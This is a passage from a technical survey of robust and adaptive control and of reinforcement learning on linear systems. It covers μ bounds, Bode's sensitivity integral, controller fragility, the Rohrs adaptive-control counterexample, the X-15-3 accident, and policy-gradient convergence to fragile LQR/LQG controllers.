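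Finding μ exactly can be hard, so engineers often calculate bounds. One method rescales the channels, which is like changing their units. If the errors are separate gains, rescaling leaves them unchanged, but it can shrink the entry of 250. Dividing that entry by 100,000 reduces the largest singular value to 0.501, almost exactly μ. Safonov and Fan report that Doyle proved this method exact for up to three separate complex errors, and that finding the best scaling is a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. Doyle and colleagues also showed that a performance requirement can be included in the calculation as an extra, fictitious error. Passing the same test then proves that every plant in the set is stable and meets the requirement.

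### Where the set comes from

A robust control theorem allows for an inexact model, but someone still has to justify the uncertainty set it assumes. Seiler's *Robust Control* (2019) shows measured responses from voice-coil motors beside the simplified model that engineers use. The motors differ from one another, and the model fits less well as frequency rises. Measurements like these can suggest a bound on the model error Δ, but they cannot prove that the error for an untested motor will fall within it.

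Some errors do not fit into a set of linear blocks. Stein simulated a controller for the X-29 with limits on how fast its control surfaces could move. Small commands produced about 100% overshoot, as the linear design predicted. A slightly larger command made the aircraft diverge once the surfaces reached their speed limit. Stein points out that every unstable plant with limited control force has a boundary beyond which it diverges, and the vessel with limited cooling had one too. Any guarantee for such a plant therefore needs a premise about how far the plant can stray.

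Simple algebra shows why a larger set reduces performance. Let S = 1/(1 + L) be the *sensitivity*, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance. Feedback helps where |S| is below 1. But S + T = 1, so S and T cannot both be small at the same frequency. If the model may be wrong by 500% at some frequency, the small-gain condition requires |T| to be below 0.2. Then |S| is at least 0.8, and feedback can remove no more than a fifth of a disturbance there. Zames proved more generally that uncertainty about the plant reduces what feedback can achieve.

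### Bode's integral

Even a perfect model leaves another limit, which Hendrik Bode published in 1945 for feedback amplifiers. For a loop whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, a later version that includes unstable plants reads

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the unstable growth rates),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. A growth rate of 6 per second means that uncontrolled errors grow like e⁶ᵗ. If nothing in the loop is unstable by itself, the right-hand side is zero. Any reduction in sensitivity at some frequencies then requires an equal increase at others, on this logarithmic scale. If the plant is unstable, the increases must outweigh the reductions. Stein compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to pile the dirt but cannot get rid of it.

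One might hope to spread the increase so thinly over very high frequencies that it does no harm. Stein replied that this would require precise control of the loop at frequencies where nobody knows how the hardware behaves. The increase must fit into the *available bandwidth*, the range in which the real loop still follows the design. With growth rate p, available bandwidth Ωₐ and good performance up to a frequency Ω₁, his idealised sensitivity curve has a peak of

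exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

For the X-29, p was 6, Ω₁ was 3 and Ωₐ was 40, all in radians per second, which gives a peak of about 1.7. The 35° limit on its phase margin comes from this calculation. Several teams applied advanced design methods to the aircraft, and they agreed only late in the project that no method could meet the standard. Stein complained that the methods made the limit hard to see. His rule of thumb was that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

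Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, repeated the analysis at NASA with detailed models of the X-29 and confirmed the value of 40. Stein had treated this value as a property of the hardware, attributing it to airframe bending and the computers' sampling rate, but Grauer found that it came mainly from the actuators and the control law together. In one model, adding the sensor and filters cut the available bandwidth from 25 to 16, and a further change to the control law raised it to 40.

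He then tried the method on the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft, which is about half as unstable. With a bandwidth estimated from the hardware, the method underestimated the peaks found in 203 detailed models. Direct checks of those models found acceptable gain and phase margins, although the requirements for this aircraft were lower than the general military ones. Grauer concluded that Stein's calculation gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design. The integral is exact, but an engineer has to estimate the bandwidth in the simplified formula.

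### Robust controllers that were fragile

A guarantee that covers a set of errors in the plant model may not cover errors in the controller. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) gave examples in which tiny changes to the coefficients of controllers designed by H-infinity, μ and related methods made the closed loop unstable. Such changes would be an implementation mismatch, since computers round coefficients and analogue components vary.

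In an exchange with Keel and Bhattacharyya, *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), P. M. Mäkilä objected that the problem was well known and could be fixed with a better design criterion, and that the examples were poor. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, recalculated the examples and largely agreed. Part of the apparent fragility came from the way Keel and Bhattacharyya measured it. They compared the smallest destabilising change with the length of the vector of all the coefficients. In a controller for a magnetic suspension, the coefficients ranged from about a thousand to nearly 10¹⁸, so the largest ones dominated that length. By this measure the controller tolerated changes of about 10⁻¹³%. Moreira and Basilio found that every coefficient could change by up to 6.58% at the same time without destabilising the system.

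Another example really was fragile. Its designers had maximised only the increase in gain that the loop could tolerate, and achieved a factor of 3.5. But a drop in gain of less than 0.1% made the loop unstable, its phase margin was 0.17°, and it tolerated coefficient errors of only 0.04%. The published controller also contained a numerical error, but a corrected version still tolerated coefficient errors of just 0.14%. Moreira and Basilio then minimised the peak of |S| instead, which keeps the loop away from instability in every direction. Their controller tolerated gains from 0.75 to 1.50 times the nominal value and coefficient errors of 14%.

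A narrower version of Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning holds. H-infinity methods do not always produce fragile controllers, but optimisation can remove any margin that the criterion leaves out, as it did with LQG. He, Rao and colleagues, in *Fragility and robustness of the control system*, likewise attribute fragility to design criteria that cause a system to lose its stability margin.

### The case against worst cases

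Critics of robust control argue that it is too conservative and too difficult. A set of possible errors doesn't show which are likely. A probabilistic description adds that information, but then someone has to justify the probabilities. The calculations are also harder for nonlinear systems. Parrilo tells students that analysis of nonlinear systems is in good shape but design is not, and that what matters in practice is what engineers can compute.

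Seiler answers the charge of conservatism by arguing that even detailed models contain "unknown unknowns". Varying a model's parameters, or running thousands of random simulations, tests only the kinds of error its designers thought to include. A bounded Δ also covers unmodelled behaviour that stays within the bound. He also points to software that now automates many of the calculations, and to his own applications in wind turbines, disk drives and flight control electronics for the Boeing 787.

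In one example, Seiler used a linear approximation of a two-jointed robot arm around its planned movement to calculate a bound on the arm's final position. The bound covered every disturbance and every error at the second joint up to stated sizes, and took 102 seconds to calculate. Random simulations of the same arm showed where it ended up in the sampled cases, but could not rule out a worse one.

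*The driver and the engineer* (Bernat, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which Doyle co-wrote, offers a different defence of robust control. It suggests that the theory may already have influenced the design of plants more than that of controllers, because its limits show engineers which sensors, actuators and computers they need. In the paper's experiment, two methods that learn from data controlled a simple simulated plant, and with enough data both came close to the best possible performance. When the input had almost no separate influence on one of the plant's two states, however, even the best possible performance was about ten times worse than in an easier version. Without a theoretical limit for comparison, an engineer might blame the learning algorithm and keep training it when the plant needed a better actuator.

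## Adaptive control: stability proofs, the Rohrs counterexample and the X-15

Robust control theorists kept the controller fixed and proved that it could tolerate a range of plants. An adaptive controller instead changes its own parameters while it runs, in response to the errors it measures, which makes it an early kind of learning system. Engineers first wanted such controllers for aircraft, because the same movement of a control surface has very different effects at different speeds and altitudes.

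Between 1978 and 1980, theorists proved that several families of adaptive controllers were stable. Charles Rohrs soon showed that these controllers could fail on a plant that a fixed controller handles easily.

### Learning to follow a reference model

In *model-reference adaptive control*, the engineer specifies a *reference model*, a simulated system that responds to commands as the plant should. The controller then adjusts itself until the plant's output follows the model's.

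Rohrs used a very simple case. The designer believes that the plant is 2/(s+1), which means that its output y obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u. The reference model is 3/(s+3), so its output yₘ obeys dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r, where r is the command. The policy is

u = k₁y + k₂r.

A designer who knew the plant would choose k₁ = −1 and k₂ = 1.5, which match the reference model exactly. The adaptive controller starts from a guess and corrects it by the rule

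dk₁/dt = −ye and dk₂/dt = −re, where e = y − yₘ.

If the output is too high while the command is positive, for example, the rule lowers k₂.

The stability proof takes a few lines. Let a and b be the errors in k₁ and k₂. Then

de/dt = −3e + 2(ay + br).

Let V = e² + 2a² + 2b². In the derivative of V, the terms containing a and b cancel, leaving dV/dt = −6e². V therefore never increases, so the error and both parameters stay bounded. A further short argument shows that e tends to zero. A quantity like V, which measures the distance from the desired behaviour and never grows, is called a *Lyapunov function*.

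This result is strong because it holds for every starting guess and every bounded command. It does not prove that the parameters reach their correct values. For that, the command must also vary enough to reveal them, a condition engineers call *sufficient richness* or *persistent excitation*.

The proofs of 1978 to 1980 extended this kind of result to much larger plants. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) lists the proofs' assumptions. (Lena Valavani had co-written one of the proofs.) The designer must know an upper limit on the plant's order, roughly the number of state variables needed to describe it, and no unmeasured disturbance may reach the output. The designer must also know the plant's exact *relative degree*, roughly the number of integrations between the command and the output,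 each of which adds as much as 90° of phase lag.

In the example, the relative degree is one, so the phase lag never exceeds 90° and a correction always pushes at least partly in the right direction. Rohrs and colleagues objected that models of physical systems are least accurate about phase lag at high frequencies, where this premise matters most.

### The unmodelled factor

In Rohrs's simulations the true plant is

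2/(s+1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor represents the unmodelled dynamics. It barely changes slow signals and its oscillations die out quickly, but it raises the relative degree from one to three.

With constant controller parameters, the loop is stable by a wide margin. Its characteristic polynomial is s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k₁, so it is stable for any k₁ between about −17 and 0.5. The ideal value of −1 therefore has a gain margin of 17. The simulations started at k₁ = −0.65 and k₂ = 1.14, where the margin is even larger.

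| Command r | Disturbance at the output | Result with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | parameters drift until the loop fails |
| 0 | constant 3 | parameters drift until the loop fails |

The first failure comes from a phase reversal. At 16.1 radians per second, the closed loop lags by 180°, so a stronger command pushes the output down, while the adaptation rule is designed for an output that goes up. The rule responds to the low output by raising k₂, which drives the output further in the wrong direction and makes the rule raise k₂ again. In the simulation, the oscillation and the parameters grew steadily, and then the system became violently unstable. It would have been stable if the parameters had been held fixed at the values they had at that moment.

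At 8 radians per second, the lag is 133°, which also breaks the 90° condition, but the simulation did not go unstable. Two adjustable parameters are enough to match the reference model at a single frequency. At 8 radians per second, the matching values are about k₁ = −5.1 and k₂ = 1.3, well inside the stable range. At 16.1 radians per second, no stable pair of values matches the model.

### Drift

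The second failure does not require a special frequency, and the last row of the table shows the simplest case. The command is zero, so the reference model's output is also zero and the controller treats all measured output as error. If z is the measured output, the rule becomes dk₁/dt = −z², so k₁ can only fall because z² is never negative.

Meanwhile, feedback holds the measured output at z = 3/(1 − 2k₁). As k₁ falls from −0.65 towards −17, the measured error shrinks from 1.3 to 0.09. An operator who watched only the error would think the controller was improving until the system became unstable. Solving the equation shows that this happens after about 800 seconds. The time is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so with a disturbance one hundredth as large, instability would take about three months to appear, and a short test would almost certainly miss it.

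An oscillating disturbance has a similar effect. It appears in both the measured output and the error, and the rule multiplies the two. The product of two oscillations at the same frequency usually has a constant part, which the rule adds up for as long as the disturbance lasts. Rohrs and colleagues describe the rule as an operator of infinite gain, because an error of limited size can change the parameters without limit.

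A disturbance d invalidates the Lyapunov proof by adding the term 2e(d + dd/dt) to dV/dt. When the error e is small, this term can be larger than 6e², and V can then grow.

Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish pioneer of adaptive control, gave another explanation in a commentary published with the 1985 paper. The controller adjusts two parameters, but a constant command can determine only one. In the example, any pair on the line k₂ = 0.5 − k₁ tracks a constant perfectly. That includes the ideal pair, −1 and 1.5, but also −18 and 18.5, which makes the loop unstable. The data do not favour any pair on the line, so a disturbance can push the parameters along it.

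### How much the counterexample refutes

In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive algorithms with confidence because instability could result "with high probability". In the 1985 version, they limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published. They said the algorithms might be usable if engineers could guarantee stability in some other way, perhaps by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

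Brian Anderson, an Australian control theorist, replied in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution* (2005) that the condition Rohrs had violated was sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a loop that violated it might still be stable. Rohrs's simulation at 8 radians per second supports this. Anderson added that working applications of adaptive control already existed.

The working applications are weaker evidence for the published algorithms, because many of them ran something different. Åström noted that several practical systems monitored the command and either added a test signal or switched adaptation off when the data were uninformative. He called this the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". The success of those systems supports adaptation with safeguards that the theorems did not include, which is a case of algorithm mismatch.

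Drift also occurs under more common conditions than the phase reversal. Rohrs and colleagues found it at every disturbance frequency they tried with a constant command, and they pointed out that real plants always have some disturbance, such as 60-hertz hum from the power supply. In their analysis, filtering the output did not stop the drift.

### Repairs and their premises

Theorists developed several repairs, most of which limit how far or how fast the parameters can move:

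- A *dead zone* stops adaptation when the error is small enough for disturbances alone to explain it.
- *Leakage* continually pulls the parameters back towards zero or another chosen value.
- *Projection* keeps the parameters inside a set chosen in advance.
- *Slow adaptation* keeps parameter changes gradual compared with the motion of the plant.
- *Rich inputs* vary the command enough to determine every parameter.

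Leakage changes the rule in the constant-disturbance example to dk₁/dt = −z² − σk₁, where σ is the strength of the leak. With σ = 0.01, k₁ stops at about −5.8 instead of falling to −17, so the loop stays stable. But a disturbance larger than about 14 would still destabilise it, so the designer needs to know roughly how large disturbances can be. The leak also pulls the parameters away from their correct values when there is no disturbance.

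The other repairs need similar knowledge. A dead zone of 0.05 would be useless in this example, because the loop fails while the error is still 0.09. Projection requires a set that contains good parameters and excludes dangerous ones. Even then, the phase reversal can cause instability while every parameter stays within the range that would be stable if the parameters were held fixed.

Rich inputs can make the ideal system settle exponentially fast, and such a system tolerates some modelling error and disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues warn that the tolerable amount may be extremely small. The inputs must also be mainly low-frequency, since a rich high-frequency command can itself trigger the phase reversal.

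The repaired theorems therefore typically assume that disturbances stay within a limit and that the unmodelled dynamics are small or fast enough. Under these assumptions, they usually guarantee that signals remain bounded and that the error becomes small, but not that it vanishes.

Anderson pointed out that a proof of boundedness permits absurdly large signals. This is true even in the ideal case, where the Lyapunov function V never increases and the squared error e² therefore cannot exceed V's starting value. If the plant and the reference model start with the same output, Rohrs's initial guesses limit the error to about 0.71. The theorem would still hold if the first guess for k₁ were wrong by 1,000, but the limit would be about 1,400.

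A related problem is *bursting*. During a quiet period, the controller's parameters drift until the loop becomes unstable. The resulting oscillation provides enough information for the controller to correct them, so the loop stabilizes and the cycle can start again. All signals may stay bounded throughout, but the first burst might still destroy an aircraft.

### Rohrs's example on a real aircraft

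In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010) reproduced these failures with a small drone. They added an adaptive controller to its commercial autopilot and used software to insert dynamics that the adaptive controller's design had ignored. With these dynamics, the response to turn commands reversed at 1.6 radians per second.

Xargay and colleagues began with hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects real control hardware to a simulated aircraft. At a frequency of 1 radian per second, the adaptive controller had a burst of about 20 seconds and commanded turn rates of up to 100° per second. The parameters then jumped to new values and good tracking resumed, but the team judged that the drone would probably have been lost if the autopilot had not limited the commands. At 1.6 radians per second, the parameters drifted and the system became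 unstable. In real flight at that frequency, the parameters drifted slowly, then diverged when the team made adaptation 1.5 times faster.

The controller could pass a test and then fail when it was repeated. In another simulation, the team added a lightly damped vibration and an oscillating disturbance, and the controller recovered within about 10 seconds. When the team switched the disturbance off and then applied it again, the system became unstable. In a further test, the controller adjusted smoothly to a jammed aileron but lost stability when the aileron started working again. An adaptive controller's parameters depend on its past inputs, so it may respond differently when a test is repeated.

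A version of leakage kept the drone stable in flight, but the drone tracked the command so poorly that it could not follow even the constant part. The team preferred *L1 adaptive control*, which two of them had developed. It estimates the combined effect of all uncertainties very quickly, then filters out the fast part of its correction before sending it to the plant. After the standard adaptive controller made the drone unstable in flight, the L1 controller restored stability in about 1.5 seconds.

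The L1 theorem requires both a limit on how strongly the uncertainty can depend on the output and a stability condition that involves the unknown plant. Because the plant is unknown, an engineer can check that condition only for plants in some stated set, much as in robust control. The flight tests covered one aircraft with particular disturbances and added dynamics, so they support the method but do not prove that other aircraft meet the theorem's premises.

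### The X-15's flight record

Aircraft flew with adaptive controllers long before these theorems existed. The X-15, an American rocket plane, made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968 and reached 6.7 times the speed of sound. Three were built, and only the third, the X-15-3, carried Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) describes how the MH-96 worked. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rotation rates by an adjustable gain, which it raised when it detected no oscillation and lowered when oscillation appeared. To perform well at every speed and altitude, it kept its gains close to the point of instability. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry, but there was no mathematical proof that the controller was stable.

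Major Michael Adams was killed on 15 November 1967 when the X-15-3 he was flying broke up on its 65th flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only fatal aerospace accident to the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

As in Parrilo's airline example, a run of successes could not rule out a serious risk. If every flight had a one-in-22 chance of losing the aircraft, 64 flights in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time. That calculation also assumes that all flights are alike, but this flight carried equipment that had never operated at such an altitude.

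The equipment was a probe in the right wingtip. NASA explains that it had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but its commercially bought motor contained a high-voltage component that arced in thin air. Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that the arcing began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system one minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, and that the disturbance lasted nearly three minutes. Warning lights came on for a flight computer and the instruments, Adams lost his pitch and roll dampers, and the aircraft began to drift to the right.

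Ground controllers had signs of trouble but kept telling Adams he looked good, and he went on with the planned experiments. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and the evidence suggests he mistook one for the other. He switched to manual control of the small rockets that steered the aircraft at high altitude, but apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96.

Just under four minutes after launch, Adams reported that he was in a spin. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin and went into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26° per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

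Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident and that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. The MH-96 was known to tend to oscillate near its maximum gain, and disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also blame managers for not requiring tests of experimental equipment under flight conditions. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, add that the electrical and instrument failures strongly affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion.

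The adaptive controller therefore contributed to the crash but did not initiate it. A stability proof that assumed working electronics and accurate measurements would not have covered the flight, although analyzing the limit cycle might have led engineers to change the controller before the flight.

### The "provably correct" X-15

Six years before NASA's reanalysis, Dydek and colleagues asked how a modern adaptive controller would have handled the flight. They simulated the X-15 and a reconstruction of the MH-96, representing the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right wing's control surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and fell into a spinning dive.

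They then substituted a design they called "provably correct". It combined optimal controllers calculated for ten points along the planned flight with an adaptive part that allowed for weakened control surfaces and limits on their movement. Under the same failure, this controller completed the flight with almost normal performance. The control surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods, because the damaged one could supply only 6° of effective movement instead of 30°.

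*Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* (Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) proves that signals stay bounded, but only for commands that vary slowly enough. The analysis for the X-15 also approximates the aircraft's motion around the planned path, and an aircraft in a spin is far from that path.

In the simulation, a large, sudden loss of control effectiveness is enough to produce a crash resembling the real one, and the new controller handles that failure much better than the old one. This does not establish that the real control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness. Dydek and colleagues chose that failure as a possible effect of the electrical fault, and it is also the kind of failure their controller was designed to handle. They could not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the recovery from the spin.

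The simulation also left out much of what NASA blamed for the crash. It replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller, neglected sensor behaviour, and included neither the misleading display nor the ground controllers. Dydek and colleagues nevertheless claimed that modern controllers would have made all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safe, which is far more than a simulation of one flight path and one failure can show. The abstract of their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more cautious. It refers to "how and what if" scenarios and names the controller after its technical features instead of calling it provably correct.

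Jeb Orr, one of NASA's investigators, said simulation alone might also have missed the MH-96's limit cycle. He studied it with describing function analysis, a pencil-and-paper technique for predicting when a nonlinear loop will oscillate.

NASA chose a more limited form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. A simple adaptive part adjusts the gain of a fixed controller, raising it when errors become too large and lowering it when unwanted oscillations appear. Engineers can relate this design directly to classical stability margins. In 2013 NASA tested it on an F/A-18 aircraft, flying more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's normal and extreme conditions.

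## Reinforcement learning on linear systems: convergence to a fragile controller

Rohrs's adaptive controllers failed when the plant broke a premise of their stability proofs. But a learning algorithm can meet every premise of its convergence proof and find the optimal policy, and a 1% change in the plant can still make the resulting controller unstable. This is easiest to see with linear plants, because engineers can calculate the optimal policy and its margins and compare them with what the algorithm finds.

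### Control problems as learning problems

A reinforcement learning program gradually changes its policy to collect more reward. Suppose it controls a linear plant and the reward at each step is the negative of the quadratic cost, −(xᵀQx + uᵀRu). As Venkataraman and Seiler point out, its task is then the LQR problem if it observes the full state, and the LQG problem if it observes only noisy, partial measurements.

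An engineer who knows the plant's matrices can compute the optimal policy by solving the Riccati equations. A model-free learner must find the same policy using only its record of actions, observations and rewards. If it fully succeeds on Doyle's plant, it arrives at Doyle's fragile controller.

### Policy gradient on LQR

*Policy gradient* methods repeatedly change a policy's parameters in the direction that reduces its cost fastest. For LQR with stepwise control, the parameters are the entries of the gain matrix K in u = −Kx, and each update is

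K ← K − η∇C(K).

Here C(K) is the expected total cost, ∇C(K) is its gradient and η is the step size. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018) proved in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that this procedure converges to the optimal policy, K*, and that a model-free version, which estimates the gradient from simulated runs, does too.

The result was not obvious, because the cost is not always bowl-shaped. With three or more state variables, two policies can each keep the plant stable while the policy halfway between them does not. Fazel and colleagues relied on a property called *gradient domination*:

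C(K) − C(K*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²,

where λ is a constant that depends on the problem. If the gradient is close to zero, the cost must be close to optimal, so the procedure cannot settle on a poor policy.

The theorem requires a linear plant, a quadratic cost and measurements of the full state. The starting states in training must vary in every direction, or the gradient can vanish at a policy that responds badly to unseen states. The learner must also begin with a policy that stabilises the plant, because an unstable policy has infinite cost and therefore no gradient.

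The chemical vessel shows why the starting policy matters. Let b = 1, let the policy be u = −kx, and add up x² + u² over all future steps. From an initial error of 1 degree, the cost is

C(k) = (1 + k²)/(1 − (1.2 − k)²),

which is finite only for k between 0.2 and 2.2 and lowest at about 0.79. With a step size of 0.01, a learner that starts at k = 1 moves smoothly to the optimum. If it starts at k = 0.25, close to instability, the slope is about −207, and the first update throws k to 2.3, where the loop is unstable. A smaller step size avoids this, but a safe choice depends on how close the first policy is to the boundary.

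Later work relaxes the need to start from a stabilizing controller. *Boundary Collisions and Weak Excitation in LQR Policy-Gradient Flows* (2026) lists *discount annealing* among the methods that do this. Discount annealing gives future costs little weight at first, then gradually increases that weight. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) also drops the requirement.

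Some of this literature uses "robustness" to describe the learning process rather than the final controller. *On the Robustness of Derivative-free Methods for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Li, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner still gets close to the optimum if the errors in its cost measurements are small enough. This result does not show that the final controller tolerates a change in the plant.

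Fazel's theorem also doesn't cover stability margins. Convergence to the optimal policy gives the vessel a robust controller only because that policy happens to have wide margins. With k = 0.79, the loop stays stable for any heater strength between about 0.25 and 2.8.

Even convergence is harder to prove with partial measurements. The policy then needs memory, and gradient methods that adjust its parameters directly can stall at suboptimal policies. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization in the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Problem*, avoided this by searching a larger space, in which the size of the controller's memory is not fixed in advance. They proved that their method converges to the lowest possible cost. The fragile controller has the lowest cost on Doyle's plant, so a learner with this guarantee would approach it.

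### Learning a model first

A learner can instead estimate the plant's matrices from data and design a policy for the estimate. *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) combines this approach with robust control. Its method, *Coarse-ID control*, fits a model, uses the data to calculate how far the true plant could plausibly be from it, and designs a policy that stabilises every plant within that distance. Earlier designers had to assume this uncertainty set.

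The guarantee holds with a probability the designer chooses, such as 95%. Given enough experiments, the policy stabilises the true plant, and its cost exceeds the optimal cost by a percentage that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments. The plant must be linear with Gaussian disturbances, and the experimenter must measure the full state and restart each experiment from the zero state. An unmodelled delay violates these conditions no matter how much data the experimenter collects.

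The statistical bounds can also be very loose. If the vessel's test commands and disturbances are equally strong, Dean and colleagues' formula requires about 500,000 experiments to guarantee with 95% probability that the estimate of b is within 0.1 of the truth. A standard statistical calculation suggests that about 400 would be enough.

For practical use, they propose the *bootstrap*, which simulates new data sets from the fitted model and measures how much the estimates vary. The resulting bound is approximate, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds exactly for a design based on it.

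The simpler alternative, *certainty equivalence*, designs the controller as if the estimate were exact. In a simulation by Dean and colleagues, this often produced unstable loops, even with abundant data. Yet Horia Mania, Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that it has the better guarantee once the estimate is accurate enough. If the error in the matrices is ε, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is at most proportional to ε², while the bound for Coarse-ID control is proportional to ε. The error typically shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments, so running 100 times as many experiments reduces the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

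The excess cost grows with roughly the square of the error because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. If the vessel's true b is 1, a policy designed for b = 1.1 has a cost 0.36% above the optimum, and one designed for b = 1.2 has a cost 1.3% above it, so doubling the error nearly quadruples the excess.

This guarantee applies only when the error is below a threshold that depends on the plant and is much smaller than the error Coarse-ID control can handle. For LQG, the threshold includes the factor Γ⁻¹¹, where Γ is 1 plus the largest norm among the matrices that describe the plant, the policy, the filter and the Riccati solution. If Γ is 10, that factor is one hundred-billionth. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so many loops will tolerate far larger errors.

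No single threshold on estimation error could work for every plant. If the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.001u(t), an error of 0.001 could produce a model in which the input has no effect, and no policy can stabilise that model.

The threshold depends on the plant, so the guarantee does not conflict with Doyle's counterexample. Mania, Tu and Recht also conclude that robust design remains important when the model error is moderate.

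### Policy search on Doyle's plant

Venkataraman and Seiler tested which policy a learner finds on their discretised version of Doyle's plant. The policy had a two-number memory and four adjustable parameters, and its form did not depend on the plant's matrices. They took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points and kept the best policy.

| | Optimal LQG controller | Best learned policy |
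|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Stable range of input gain | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.07° | 0.33° |

The learned policy came within 8.3% of the optimal cost, but an input 1.1% stronger than in training would make it unstable. It tolerates slightly more than the optimal policy does because the search stopped before reaching the optimum, and a longer search that got there would remove most of that extra margin.

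Scarce data cannot explain the fragility, because the program calculated every cost and gradient exactly from the model, as if it had unlimited data. A real learner would estimate them from runs. The experiment therefore shows which controller policy search converges to on this plant, but not how many runs a real learner would need to reach it. Venkataraman and Seiler warn that a policy trained on one robot could fail on another of the same type because of manufacturing tolerances.

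Twenty-five searches on the flexible-aircraft model used a policy with too little memory to represent the optimal controller. The learned policies scored 4% to 18% worse than the optimum on the training objective. The gain increase they were guaranteed to tolerate, even with some phase error, ranged from 1.3% to 31%. Some searches found much more robust policies, but only by chance, because the reward did not measure robustness.

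### Adding robustness to the objective

To reduce this fragility, Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the policy's commands by 1 + δ during training, choosing δ at random from a range such as −0.1 to 0.1. A policy that becomes unstable somewhere in that range has a very high cost, so the search moves away from it. They tried ranges from ±10% to ±40% and repeated each search 20 times on Doyle's plant. Wider ranges gave larger margins but also raised the cost.

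In a calculation on Doyle's original plant with q = σ = 60, the optimal controller tolerates only 1% of extra gain. Loop transfer recovery can raise this tolerance to 2% by increasing the cost about 4%, or to nearly 5% by increasing it 25%. At a tolerance of 16%, the cost is 2.3 times the optimum. Other repairs may increase the cost less.

Venkataraman and Seiler had no theorem for their method and left its theoretical basis to future work. Training also covers only the errors that the designer samples, which here are changes in the strength of the input. Even within that range, short runs can miss the slow instability just beyond Doyle's limit.

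More recent work accounts for uncertainty during optimisation. *LQR for Systems with Probabilistic Parametric Uncertainties* (2026) develops a gradient method for plants whose parameters follow a probability distribution. It cites an earlier proof that policy optimisation can converge globally while keeping an H-infinity robustness guarantee, a result that addresses model error as well as convergence.

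Another option is to cap the peak of the sensitivity |S|. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) gives the resulting margins for a plant with one input and one output. If the peak is below γ, the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(1/(2γ)), and the loop tolerates an increase in gain by a factor of at least γ/(γ − 1). A cap of 1.3 ensures a phase margin of at least 45° and tolerance for a 4.3-fold increase in gain.

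Doyle's controller with q = σ = 60 has a peak of at least 101, so a learner held to any reasonable cap on the peak could not converge to it. But enforcing the cap requires the plant's frequency response, from a model or measurements. Bode's integral also makes very low caps impossible to meet on some unstable plants.

### How much data a fragile problem needs

Fragility also makes the optimum expensive to find. Lee and colleagues consider an experimenter who records N runs of a plant with unknown parameters θ. Any algorithm may then turn the record into a linear controller, provided its closed loops stay within some fixed bound. Once N is large enough, the algorithm's expected excess cost is at least

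Tr(H·FI⁻¹)/(4N).

- FI is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much one run reveals about θ.
- H is the *Hessian*, which measures how sharply the cost on the true plant rises when the controller comes from slightly wrong parameters.
- Tr is the *trace*, which here adds up the contributions of all the unknown parameters.

With a single unknown parameter, the lower bound is H/(4N·FI). It has this form because the best estimates have an average squared error of about 1/(N·FI), and a small error e raises the cost by about ½He². Certainty equivalence therefore has an expected excess cost of about H/(2N·FI), only twice the lower bound.

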